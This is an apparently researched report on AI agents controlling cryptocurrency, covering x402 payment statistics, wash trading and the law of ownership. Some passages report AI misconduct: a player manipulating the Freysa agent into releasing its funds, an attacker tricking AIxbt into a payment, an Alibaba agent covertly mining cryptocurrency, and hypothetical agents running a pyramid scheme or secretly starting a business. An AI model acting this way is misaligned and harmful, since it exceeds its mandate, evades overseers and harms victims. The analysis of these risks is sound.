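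In October 2024, Ayrey said that he controlled the bot's wallet but that the bot wrote all its own posts, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. He was responding after traders took a misspelled word as a sign that a human was writing the posts, and GOAT lost nearly 60% of its price, or more than $150 million in market value. He planned to hand the wallet to a legal entity, and ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that he promised not to change its holdings until a transparent form of governance existed.

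The bot had some intelligence autonomy because it chose its own words, but it lacked even the automation of an ordinary agent wallet. It could ask for money, and Ayrey would consider the request. According to Index.vn, he has compared the funds to a child star's trust fund. Others describe the bot as having a larger role. The blockchain analysis company Arkham (2024) presents it as creating a wallet and replying with the address, and Qu and colleagues call it an autonomous chatbot that manages a cryptocurrency wallet. Ayrey's statement is better evidence of who could spend the money.

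What happened to the money is only partly clear. Whoever controlled the bitcoin wallet moved most of Andreessen's gift through other wallets, and the Daily Dot could not establish whether the bot had ever used the wallet. Donors also sent more than 500 kinds of tokens, according to CryptoRank. By early 2025 Ayrey was setting up a foundation for them and looking for ways to sell some without crashing their prices, while lawyers tried to keep him from having to pay the tax himself.

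In the game Freysa, developers gave an AI agent a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to release the money. Players paid for each message they sent to try to get the money. In November 2024, after hundreds of failed attempts, a player persuaded the agent that its function for sending money was really for receiving it, and the agent sent the player the whole pot, about $47,000 in ether. This shows that the agent's decision could trigger a payment, and that a player could empty its wallet without having a key. It doesn't show whether the developers could also have taken the money out, which depends on who else had a key or could change the code.

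Spore.fun is closer to the sealed design. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, which provides sealed hardware for blockchain projects, built it as an arena where agents compete and reproduce. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites a case study by Hu and Rong, whose title describes the participants as "sovereign AI agents on TEE-secured blockchains". Sealed hardware suggests that the agents' keys were out of human reach, but it isn't clear whether the developers kept a way in, such as through updates.

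Humans still had influence over the agents. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that each agent has its own token and may produce two "children" when the token's total valuation reaches $500,000. The parent's token holders then vote on what the children will be like. Reaching the threshold does not mean an agent has much money to spend. If a billion tokens exist and the latest buyer paid $0.0005 for one, the valuation is $500,000, even if the agent's wallet is nearly empty.

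It is unclear what the Spore.fun agents did with their income. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on issuing speculative tokens, which makes them fragile. Truth Terminal's wealth came from gifts and speculation. Neither case shows that an agent can support itself by selling useful work.

### The harms that Marino and Juels expect

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that combining these technologies makes new kinds of harm possible, a risk that would apply if software did get sole control of money. Juels also co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, so the sceptical view of wallets and the warning about them come partly from the same person.

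Their main example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Marino and Juels use the example to explain three problems:

- **Autonomy.** No bank can stop the payments, and usually nobody can delete the contract, which may go on taking victims' money after the agent itself is gone.
- **Anonymity.** Investigators may be unable to trace the contract to the agent, or even to tell whether a human or a program wrote it.
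- **Automaticity.** A smart contract pays as soon as its conditions are met, so suppliers and accomplices will work for the agent without having to trust it. Some may not know that their employer is a program.

They also describe accidents that have already happened. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in ether. Mistakes like these can be expensive because the payments are irreversible, but an agent can make them whether or not a human has a copy of its key. More worryingly, researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to. Taking away an agent's wallet doesn't protect against this if the agent can get another by itself.

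Marino and Juels discuss several replies, including that cryptocurrency is better controlled than its reputation suggests. Exchanges identify customers, investigators can follow payments on the public ledger, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once. They accept that this makes the harms milder, but add that a capable agent could learn to avoid the controls. The reply about controls is fairly strong for agents that keep their money in USDC. To avoid a freeze by Circle, which issues USDC, an agent would have to move its money into something like ether, and a fall in ether's price might cost the agent more than its weekly profit.

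Another reply is that these are old cryptocurrency crimes with a new perpetrator. Marino and Juels answer that agents can act on a much larger scale than people, make mistakes of their own, and may seek money as a step towards almost any goal. But a pyramid scheme that a human puts on a blockchain is just as hard to delete. The new difficulty would be having nobody left to arrest. In their example, a human operator gave the instruction and might still be found. The difficulty would arise with an agent like those that Qu and colleagues describe, running long after its developer had lost control or interest.

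Marino and Juels propose testing agents for harmful use of cryptocurrency before release, using wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, building kill switches into the contracts that agents create, and requiring human approval for unusual payments. Most of these measures give a person some control, so a developer who wants a wallet that no human controls has no reason to adopt them. Qu and colleagues therefore propose placing some checks elsewhere, such as monitoring for software that rents servers in unusual patterns.

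## How much agents pay today, and whether the payers are agents

Known x402 payments have totaled about $50 million since the protocol launched in May 2025. By one estimate, AI agents made between $150,000 and $1.9 million of that. Much of the rest appears to have come from ordinary scripts, token speculators and people paying themselves. Other published totals range from $15 million for almost a year to $2.6 billion for a single month, mostly because people count different things.

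### The rival counts

In June 2026 Brian Armstrong said x402 had handled more than 160 million transactions in the previous year, according to The Defiant's *Brian Armstrong Says Coinbase Processes $1T in Stablecoin Payments Annually*. Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis, counted more than 138 million on the Base network alone, BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reported. That count covers the 16 months to September 2026. The Turkish news article *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* points out that it measures payments, not users or dollars.

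Other counts include the amount paid. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, measured payments on three blockchains for TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company. Visa, working with the data firm Artemis, published only filtered figures. The main academic count is in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The data company Bitquery used the broadest definition, in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

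| Who counted | Period | Chains | Payments | Value | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Year to June 2026 | x402 overall | Over 160 million | Not given | All x402 payments |
| Chainalysis | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base | Over 138 million | Not given | All x402 payments |
| TRM Labs | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Payments through known facilitators |
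| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Payments through known facilitators |
| Ling and colleagues | The same | Solana | 49.5 million | $9.0 million | The same, by a rougher rule |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | 109.6 million | $15.0 million, later $19 million | Payments left after a filter for wash trades and tests |
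| Bitquery | August 2026 | Five Ethereum-type networks | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | Every USDC transfer made with a signed authorisation |

Most of the groups that produced these counts sell something to this market. Coinbase runs the largest facilitator and gains if x402 looks busy. Visa paid for the Artemis research and contributed to the rival Machine Payments Protocol. TRM sells compliance monitoring, and Hodge ends by calling for "agentic compliance". It is therefore reassuring that the university researchers come close to TRM's total. Ling and colleagues' figures for Base and Solana add up to 186 million payments and $53 million, although they cover a shorter period and leave out Polygon.

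The sums are small either way. The trading firm Keyrock estimates that all agent-based transactions totaled $73 million in a year, which is more than any of the facilitator counts. Visa processes $14.5 trillion a year, according to Roberts, so it handles $73 million in under three minutes.

Dividing Visa's two figures gives an average payment:

$15.0 million / 109.6 million ≈ $0.14

Visa's page describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, which doesn't fit its totals. Visa may mean the typical payment, which is much smaller because a few large payments pull the average up. Bitquery found a median of 0.6 cents on Base in August. The count of 109.6 million may also include payments that Artemis's filter normally removes. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, which uses Artemis data, puts the busiest month at 4.85 million transactions, so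 twelve months at that rate would total only 58 million. If the filter behind that figure is the right one, the average was at least 26 cents.

### Which addresses to count

Blockchains do not label x402 payments. The USDC contract on Base records an event whenever someone collects on a signed authorisation, but shops, trading venues and other businesses use these authorisations too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore treats a count of these transfers as an upper limit on the number of x402 payments.

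Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million such transfers on Base, worth $772 million. Keeping only those submitted by one of 30 known facilitators removed less than 3% of the transfers but 94% of the dollar value. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted a signed authorisation would instead have given a total of $42.3 billion.

Bitquery's total is high because it doesn't use a list of facilitators. About 88% of the money it counted for August passed through a single Arbitrum contract that moves USDC from one blockchain to another. Bitquery says these transfers have nothing to do with agents.

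Even counts that use a list can differ widely. In their security study, Ling and colleagues cite the data service Dune for about 130 million x402 transactions by mid-May 2026, with 54% of them on Base. That is about 70 million on Base, roughly half of what the later study found there five weeks on. Traffic that spring was too light for those five weeks to account for the difference, so the two must have counted different things.

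The protocol's own website shows much higher payment volume than other sources. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compared three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million from x402.org, about $3 million from the data firm Allium, and $1.6 million after Artemis's filter. Levine is an investor at a16z crypto, a venture capital firm with no obvious reason to understate the sector's activity. In August the website still showed $24.24 million for the past 30 days, according to Solana Compass' *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions for the first time*. Cryptopolitan reported $367,950 for the week of 17 August, or about $1.6 million a month at that rate. The website's figure may have been out of date.

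### Wash trading and token launches

Wash trading means trading with yourself to make a market look busy. There is an incentive to do it on x402 because public rankings sort services by number of transactions, and some tokens are promoted using those numbers. It also costs the trader very little, since the facilitator usually covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments on Base for about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would pay.

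The crudest method is to send money from a wallet to itself. In November 2025 three wallets did this 27 million times, about a fifth of all payments in the study, and stopped within two seconds of one another.

In a less obvious method, one address sends money to many wallets, the wallets pay a single "hub", and the hub returns the money to the first address. The largest cluster of this kind belongs to a service called lnpay. Its 337 wallets started with $40 or $50 each and made 31.6 million payments to one hub. Of the $415,765 that reached the hub, $408,848 went back to the original funder, so the cluster produced 23% of Base's payments at a net cost of less than $7,000. Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent, and some clusters like this may reflect a company's internal bookkeeping for real customers, but the payments are not between independent parties.

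Token launches inflate the totals in a different way. The first surge in x402 traffic, in late October 2025, followed the launch of PING, a token that people obtained by paying through the protocol. These buyers may well have been real, but they were speculating on a token rather than buying data or computing time. Hodge also finds that speculation dominated identifiable x402 sales in late 2025.

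On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging a fee per settlement, and traffic collapsed the same day. Some fleets were shutting down around then anyway, so the fee may not explain the whole drop. The number of paying wallets had already been falling, from 175,234 in October to 14,581 in January, while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832, the opposite of what new customers would have produced.

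### What the filters remove

Artemis's filter, by the analyst Lucas Shin, is the best known. It flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or cycle funds between addresses, according to Levine. Vaughn describes the second pattern as a seller's takings flowing back through the system. Artemis doesn't publish the detailed rules, so that projects can't design around them, and it keeps changing them, according to the research firm Four Pillars.

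CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* reports that Artemis classed about 48% of transactions and 81% of volume as artificial for December 2025. Total volume at that point was more than $335 million, so about $64 million passed the filter. That is over four times the $15 million that Visa and Artemis later published for a period running to April 2026. Artemis must have changed its rules or its list of addresses in between, but outsiders can't tell which because the rules are private.

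The artificial share also varies widely. It averaged 64% between November 2025 and February 2026 and reached 90% on one day. Four Pillars later reported that it had dropped to between 20% and 30%.

A case on the Polygon network shows how hard it is to judge which payments are real. In the last two weeks of January 2026, the filter passed about 2.2 million payments there as real. Four Pillars found that 30 new wallets had made 92% of them. Each wallet paid between 3,771 and 3,860 times a day, almost always exactly one cent to the same address, and nearly all of the wallets stopped around 1 February. The address belongs to AISA, a platform where agents can buy data from X. Four Pillars couldn't say whether the payments came from a heavy customer, a large test or an attempt to inflate the numbers. In August, Bitquery found the same address receiving millions of one-cent payments.

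Ling and colleagues publish their rules. They link wallets that share an unusual funder, or whose addresses share an improbable pattern of characters, and then sort each payment by whether the money leaves the group:

| Category on Base | Test | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and seller belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
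| Unattributed | The money reaches someone outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

A wallet company may fund thousands of customers' agents from one account, which would make honest customers look like a wash-trading fleet. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and call only the first category manufactured. They estimate genuine demand on Base at between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money that reached a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue from outside that seller's own group, so it misses private services that don't advertise. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026), a more recent measurement of the same kind, traced $32,900 to catalogued sellers on Base in 30 days.

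Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million on three chains. Visa's $15 million to $19 million and Ling and colleagues' upper limit are similar, so the evidence seems to suggest that less than half of the money came from genuine payments. The share could be much lower, because filters can miss fake payments.

### A few thousand payers

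Roughly 4,000 wallets account for about 90% of the adjusted spending, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. If the total is $19 million, those wallets spent an average of about $4,300 each. Wang and colleagues note that the public index x402scan lists more than 400,000 buyers. Nearly all of them must therefore have spent a few dollars at most.

There are fewer independent payers than wallets. Ling and colleagues found that 112 wallets made over half of the payments on Base. When they grouped wallets by operator, three operators made over half. In Bitquery's data, one wallet on Base bought something from the same seller three times a second for 52 days. That wallet and the one-cent traffic on Polygon made up 83% of the payments Bitquery classed as coming from agents. The remaining payments, about 2.2 million a month, were spread over thousands of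 buyers and sellers.

Most sellers are tiny as well. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 84,314 selling addresses on Base and only 16,892 buying ones. According to Bitquery, the median seller there received $2.50 in August, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers received any payment the next month. But of the 95 sellers with at least a thousand payments in July, 97% were still trading in August.

### Telling agents from scripts

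A genuine customer isn't necessarily an AI agent. A developer can write a ten-line script that buys a weather report every hour, and its payments look just like an agent's. Some datasets don't separate the two. Dune's *Agentic payments* classes a payment as agentic because of the protocol it used, and Bitquery does so mainly because the amount is small.

Hodge tried to separate the two with a permissive test and a strict one, starting from the $25.6 million that survived the first screens. Under the permissive test, a payer could be an agent if a facilitator submitted its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to have paid more than one seller or to appear in an ERC-8004 registry. The results were 7.5% and 0.6%:

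$25.62 million × 0.075 ≈ $1.92 million

$25.62 million × 0.006 ≈ $154,000

The price rule is based on the idea that an agent shops around, while a script buys the same thing repeatedly. Hodge concedes that this misses agents with a single job. A simple script could also pass the permissive test if it bought AI answers priced by length, because it would pay a different amount each time. ERC-8004 registration is weak evidence too, because anyone can register anything. The range is still the best available, but it depends heavily on a guess about how agents shop.

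Ling and colleagues looked at the time of day instead. They gave each frequent payer a score that is zero if its payments arrive evenly around the clock and rises as they bunch into part of the day. The median score was 0.08 for payers in the fictitious category and 0.79 for customers of advertised services, whose buying seems to follow human waking hours. This suggests that people are behind many of the real purchases, perhaps because a person has to ask an agent for something before it buys anything. But an agent working for nobody would have no reason to buy more at some hours than at others, so this measure would group it with the wash traders.

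### Whether a wallet has a human owner

None of these datasets shows whether a human owns the money, because an address looks the same either way. Bitquery notes that the ledger doesn't even record whether an AI operates a wallet. Hodge adds that most participants haven't declared an owner in a registry.

Refills are the closest thing to a clue about whether the payers are agents. Among wallets that paid on at least two days, Chainalysis found that 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026 received more money within 30 days, up from 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis takes this as a sign of lasting use. The refills suggest that someone is looking after these wallets, but the sender could be another program, and wash traders also refill their wallets.

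The counts also measure only spending. An agent that held a million dollars and bought nothing through x402 would not appear in any of them, and neither would the gifts and tokens that made Truth Terminal famous.

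## Who owns the money when software holds the key

Blockchain data can't show whether a wallet has a human owner. Under property law, only a legal person can own property, so the money at an agent's address belongs to someone else or to no one, even if the agent controls the key.

There is little dispute that software cannot own money under current law. Hoppe's analysis of agent wallets and Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a law firm's alert about agents in decentralised finance, both rely on this. Legislators could give software legal personality, or people could form a company around it, but otherwise someone else must own the money. The first candidate is usually the deployer, the person or company that set the agent running.

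### Electronic agents in US contract law

The main US text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model law published by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999 and adopted by every state except New York. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means "used independently" to start an action or respond to one, without review by an individual. Despite its name, an electronic agent is a tool and not an agent in the legal sense. Cahill describes it as a means by which the deploying party itself acts. When a company's agent buys a database search through x402, the contract is between the company and the seller.

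UETA lets two programs form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, also covers a program that deals with a human, and leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law. Under a separate section, an electronic signature is "attributable to a person" if it was that person's act, and a court may accept any kind of evidence for this, including evidence that a security procedure worked. A seller who could show that the signing key existed only on a company's server would have a good case for attributing the signature to that company.

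The federal E-SIGN statute has a similar rule for contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither statute explains how to decide whether an action is attributable to a person when the agent has departed from its instructions. Cahill knows of no court that has directly applied these provisions to a semi-autonomous AI agent.

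The precedents involve simpler machines. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers direct. That reasoning fits a script that buys a weather report every hour better than an agent that turns "find me good data" into forty steps nobody chose. But if courts let deployers out of such contracts, those who gave the vaguest instructions would be best protected, and sellers could never rely on an agent's order. Gamma Law, Hoppe's firm, expects courts to be reluctant to cancel an agreement merely because no human reviewed each step, according to PYMNTS.

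UETA also sometimes lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that contract terms cannot remove this right, and interprets it as protecting customers even where a provider's terms make them responsible for all of the agent's mistakes. That interpretation may go too far, because the rule covers the individual's errors and does not clearly cover the agent's. The rule also does not help a company whose agent buys from another company's agent. Because nobody can reverse a settled stablecoin payment, a customer who wins still needs the seller to send the money back.

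### Article 12 and the word "person"

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a set of model laws for US states. Its Article 12, from 2022, covers tokens and similar assets, which it calls "controllable electronic records". Mondaq's *Green grass and high tides for crypto* gives the definition as a record in an electronic medium that someone can subject to control, with exceptions such as deposit accounts. Stablecoins that carry a right to payment may fall partly under related rules, which use the same test of control.

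New York's version took effect in June 2026. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), gives a person control on three conditions:

1. The person can enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record.
2. The person has the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control.
3. The person can readily identify itself as having these powers. A cryptographic key is enough, so nobody has to give a name.

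Article 12 of the UCC allows for anonymous wallets, but its conditions for control all apply to a "person", which the UCC defines as an individual, a company or another legal or commercial entity. An agent therefore has no control in this sense, even if it signs every transfer. If the agent is a company's tool, the company has control.

A power can be "exclusive" even if a program limits it or two people share it. In Circle's two-share wallets, for example, the user can't sign without Circle. The user's power would not be exclusive if Circle could sign alone, but it can't, so a user who bought the tokens from a third party has control. A user who acquired them from Circle might not, because a shared power is also not exclusive when the person whose signature the user needs is the one who transferred the tokens.

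It is harder to say who has control under Article 12 when the key is sealed inside hardware that no human can reach. The deployer might argue that they have the power to transfer the tokens because the agent does so on their orders. If the agent doesn't take orders, it seems that no person has control. Article 12 lets someone have control through another person, such as a custodian who acknowledges holding the tokens for a customer, but software can't fill that role because it isn't a person.

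Lack of control in this sense doesn't make the tokens ownerless. Under Article 12, control mainly determines who wins when two people claim the same token. A buyer who gives value, obtains control in good faith and has no notice of another claim takes the token free of that claim. Suppose a thief copies a company's key and spends 50 USDC on computing time from an honest seller. The thief never had title, but the seller can keep the USDC, and the company has to pursue the thief. The result should be the same if the thief hijacked the agent instead of copying the key. An x402 seller sees only an address, so it will rarely have notice of another claim.

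English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things a person can physically possess, and rights a person can enforce by suing, such as debts. Tokens fit neither category well. The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law in December 2025, provides that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither. Parliament left the courts to decide which digital things qualify, and did not include a test of control like the one in Article 12. The Act does not expand who can own property.

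### Money that people put in

In the simplest case, a company that sends 100 USDC to its agent's address still owns the money, because ownership can pass only to a recipient that can own property. This is true even if the company's website describes the money as the agent's.

Ownership is harder to determine when one party operates the agent and another supplies the money. In Amazon's AgentCore payments, an end user may fund a wallet that a travel company's agent spends from. The user is the natural owner of any unspent money, unless the terms say otherwise. But if the user has bought prepaid credit, the travel company may own the tokens and owe the user only a service. The difference would matter most if the travel company went bankrupt, because a user who owned the tokens could ask for them back, while a user with unused credit would have to claim alongside the other creditors.

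Ownership is less clear when someone gives money to an agent. When Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin, the bot could not become the owner. He may have made a gift to Andy Ayrey, who controlled the bot's wallet. Ayrey may instead hold the money on trust for a purpose Andreessen had in mind, or the gift may have failed, in which case Andreessen still owns whatever is left. A court would look at what the two men said and intended. The same question arises for every stranger who sent the bot tokens, which is a good reason to set up a legal entity before the money arrives.

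### Money the agent earned

If a deployer tells an agent to sell its services, the deployer usually owns the proceeds under contract law, because the customer has dealt with the deployer through a tool and owes the deployer the price.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, reaches the same answer through property law, and the argument also covers earnings that no human asked for. Fagan relies on accession, the principle that the owner of one thing also owns whatever is prominently connected to it. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest usually belongs to the owner of the money that earned it.

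Fagan tests the principle on an imaginary company, Parent, Inc. Parent builds a program called Orphan AI to look for inventions that would link existing patents, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the program sets up a separate business, keeps some of its discoveries secret and sells medical software based on them. Under present law the program probably couldn't set up such a business, because a company needs people behind it, so Fagan assumes a change in the law to see who would own the profits.

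The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an AI agent that another agent created without a human's instruction. Fagan disagrees. The usual examples of accession don't quite fit, since a calf needs its mother and a crop needs its soil, while software can run indefinitely and far from its creator. The closest comparison is with goods that two people have mixed together, which go to the person who supplied the more valuable part. The created agent, Orphan AI, did most of the work, but it couldn't have done any of it without Parent, the agent that created it.

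Fagan admits that other measures are possible. David Hume thought that one part of a compound object might count for more because its existence is "more separate and independent", which would favour Orphan AI. Fagan decides between the two by looking at incentives. If Parent could lose the profits from what its program discovers, it would spend less on developing the program. Splitting the profits would also weaken the incentive, so Parent should get everything.

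The comparison of contributions is the weak step. By the same reasoning, a school could claim its graduates' salaries, since they couldn't have earned them without an education. The cases differ only because of the rule that Orphan AI, unlike a graduate, can't own things. That rule leaves Parent with no rival claimant, so nobody needs to weigh the contributions.

In practice, the rival claimants to an agent's money will be other people. An agent that earns $200 a week from blog posts may have a user who gave the instructions, a developer who wrote the software and a company that supplied the model. Accession doesn't determine which of them corresponds to Parent, but their contracts usually do. The user who pays for the service normally keeps what the agent earns.

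Accession is more useful when there is no contract. The agent that began mining cryptocurrency during its development at Alibaba had no customer and no instruction to mine. Under accession, any coins it mined would belong to Alibaba if Alibaba's computers and electricity produced them. If the agent had used a stranger's machines, the stranger would have a strong claim to the coins.

### Money the deployer has abandoned

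Most forgotten agents still have an owner, even though people call a wallet abandoned when nobody has touched it for a year. In law, abandonment normally requires an intention to give up ownership, so an owner who stops watching the wallet or loses its key has not abandoned the tokens. If the owner dies, the tokens pass to the heirs, even if no heir can move them. If a company closes down, its assets go to its creditors and then its shareholders, and in England anything left when the company is dissolved goes to the Crown.

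US states' unclaimed-property laws mostly work by requiring the firm that holds forgotten money, such as a bank or an exchange, to hand it over to the state, but no such firm holds the money in a self-hosted wallet.

Fagan is interested in agents that nobody can trace to a creator, and starts from the law of lost things. A $20 note on a restaurant floor is lost, and generally goes to the finder. A note inside a wallet is more likely to count as mislaid. The restaurant keeps the wallet for the owner, who may remember leaving it there, and can eventually become its owner. A captured wild animal that escapes belongs to nobody again unless its owner recaptures it fairly quickly. Fagan thinks an agent that its creator can't find is more like the loose note or the escaped animal, and proposes different rules depending on where the agent is:

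| Situation | Who gets the agent | Fagan's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable to its creator | The creator | Creators invest more if they keep all the returns |
| Untraceable, on a server that only one firm uses | That firm | The agent probably came from inside the firm, which can also switch it off |
| Untraceable, on a public cloud service | The first person to decrypt it and take control | It quickly gets an owner who will look after it and pay its taxes |
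| Untraceable, harmful and hard to find | Nobody in particular; whoever captures or destroys it earns a bounty | People will hunt for agents that aren't worth owning |

A cloud company such as Amazon doesn't own an agent merely because the agent runs on its machines. Fagan argues that Amazon did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. A race to capture the agent wastes the losers' effort, but Fagan considers the race worthwhile if ownership is valuable enough. A winner who has no use for the agent can sell it.

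These rules concern the agent's code, and whoever takes over the code gets the money only if the code gives them access to the key. They may find the key in a file and collect everything at the address, but if the key is sealed in the machine, they may get nothing. The rule for private servers is also hard to extend to tokens, because the tokens aren't on any one firm's server.

US computer-crime law is also an obstacle, as Fagan acknowledges. A person who broke into a stranger's cloud account to capture an ownerless agent would risk prosecution, so legislators would have to legalize such captures first.

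Fagan argues that giving lost agents to finders wouldn't discourage people from building them, because people don't plan on losing things. Suppose an agent is worth 100 to its creator and costs 91 to build. A creator who expects a 10% chance of losing it values it at 90 (0.9 × 100) and doesn't build it, while one who ignores the risk does. Fagan's argument assumes that all creators ignore the risk. But a company that runs ten thousand agents will know roughly how many it loses each year, and giving those agents to finders would lower its expected return.

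### When nobody can find the deployer

Money can have an owner whom nobody can identify. A court that could not discover who funded a wallet would have no reason to conclude that the money in it belonged to nobody, and the owner could turn up later with proof.

Fagan worries about people who deliberately hide their connection to an AI agent. Cowen described how someone might be tempted to program an agent to do useful work, renounce ownership, and keep using its services tax-free. An agent that pays no tax can undercut one that does. In Fagan's example of a simple tax-filing service, customers who don't care who runs it would move to the untaxed version, and services with known owners would decline. Giving hidden agents to the first person who captures them would give them an owner who can pay the tax and answer for any damage they cause.

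The tax advantage is small for an agent that barely covers its costs. An agent that makes a profit of $12 a week would save about $2.50 a week by avoiding the 21% US federal corporate tax. The advantage would be larger for an agent with high profits, but avoiding liability could be worth far more than avoiding tax.

Bounties give people a reason to capture agents that are worth less than they cost to capture. If an agent's code and wallet are worth $300 and decrypting them costs $1,000, nobody will try without a reward of at least $700. Fagan sees no point in simply declaring the government the owner, because it would still have to find the agent and, without competitors, would have little reason to hurry.

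The biggest problem with first possession here is that outsiders can't tell a private owner from a missing one. If an untraceable owner counted as no owner, a thief could empty any anonymous wallet and claim to have taken the money from an ownerless agent. The law would need at least a public notice, a waiting period and a way for the owner to prove a claim, perhaps by signing a message with the key. These steps would slow the transfers that Fagan wants to speed up. They would also be hard on an owner who had lost the key and had to prove ownership some other way.

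### Van Loon and the smart contract nobody owns

A developer might try to leave an agent's money without an owner by putting it in a smart contract that no human can change. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a US appeals court held that such a contract isn't property under one federal statute.

The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hide where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a pool and receives a secret withdrawal key. Anyone who presents that key can withdraw 100 ether to a different address. If the pool has enough users, outsiders can't tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. North Korean hackers were among the users. In 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, including at least twenty contracts that nobody could alter. The Treasury relied on a 1977 statute that lets the president block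 "property" in which a foreign person has an interest.

Six users sued and won. Willett reasoned that property must be "capable of being owned", and that owning something requires at least some power over it, above all the power to exclude others. The developers had given up that power in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could change the pool contracts, remove them or stop anyone from using them, so the North Korean users could still retrieve their assets despite the sanctions.

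The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts or services, both of which its regulations list as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties and that the programs had no second party. The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, but Willett rejected the comparison because a vending machine's owner can unplug it, while no one could turn off these programs.

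This almost certainly doesn't apply to the tokens inside when they are ordinary deposits. Willett lists money among the things people can own, and says the withdrawal key entitles its holder to take out the deposited amount. A depositor who alone has the key to 100 ether can exclude everyone else from it, and so passes the test that the pool contract failed.

While explaining why the pools weren't legal contracts, Willett wrote that no one can control them "or the Ether deposited in the pools". A lawyer could use this to argue that money in an unchangeable smart contract has no owner, but Willett was addressing whether an operator was the other party to an agreement. The court did not have to decide who owned the ether, and the depositors could withdraw it.

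The harder case is a contract that pays only on the orders of an agent whose key is sealed in hardware, with no withdrawal key for any human. Unlike the pool contracts, which failed the test because nobody could keep anyone out, the locked tokens are closed to everyone except the agent. People have given up control of them, but a thing doesn't normally lose its owner just because the owner can't reach it. A gold coin at the bottom of a lake still belongs to somebody. If the tokens are USDC, Circle can also stop them from moving, so people still have some power over them.

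The developer might still have given up the money on purpose, but that would be abandonment, which depends on the developer's intent. The ruling is also narrow. It interprets a word in a sanctions statute, and it binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, another law firm's commentary, notes that the reasoning wouldn't seem to apply where someone keeps some control over a contract. The owner of a wallet contract keeps a lot of control when the agent has a session key and a human has the main key.

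### Whom a payee or victim can sue

Since an agent owns nothing, a judgment against it would be worthless even if a court could give one. An unpaid seller or a defrauded customer needs a defendant who is a legal person and has money. Hoppe correctly complains that agent wallets move money without becoming responsible for it, but a delivery van isn't responsible for anything either, and people injured by vans do get compensation. Compensation for losses caused by an agent depends on whether the law can identify someone in the position of the van's driver or owner.

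PYMNTS reports that the law firm Gamma Law expects courts to rely on "functional attribution." If a wallet acts under authority that a user delegated, courts will probably treat the payment as the user's own. The firm warns that "broad instructions create broad exposure." For example, a company that tells its agent to cut transaction costs may be held responsible for the agent's use of a dubious intermediary.

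An unpaid seller's claim against the deployer is a contract claim. Someone who never agreed to deal with the agent needs another kind of claim, such as negligence or product liability. Negligence requires proof that a person failed to take reasonable care, for example by giving an agent a large balance, no spending cap and access to the inbox that receives its login codes. A product liability claim is against the company that supplied a defective agent or wallet. Gamma Law expects courts to consider who had control, how predictable the harm was and what safeguards were in place.

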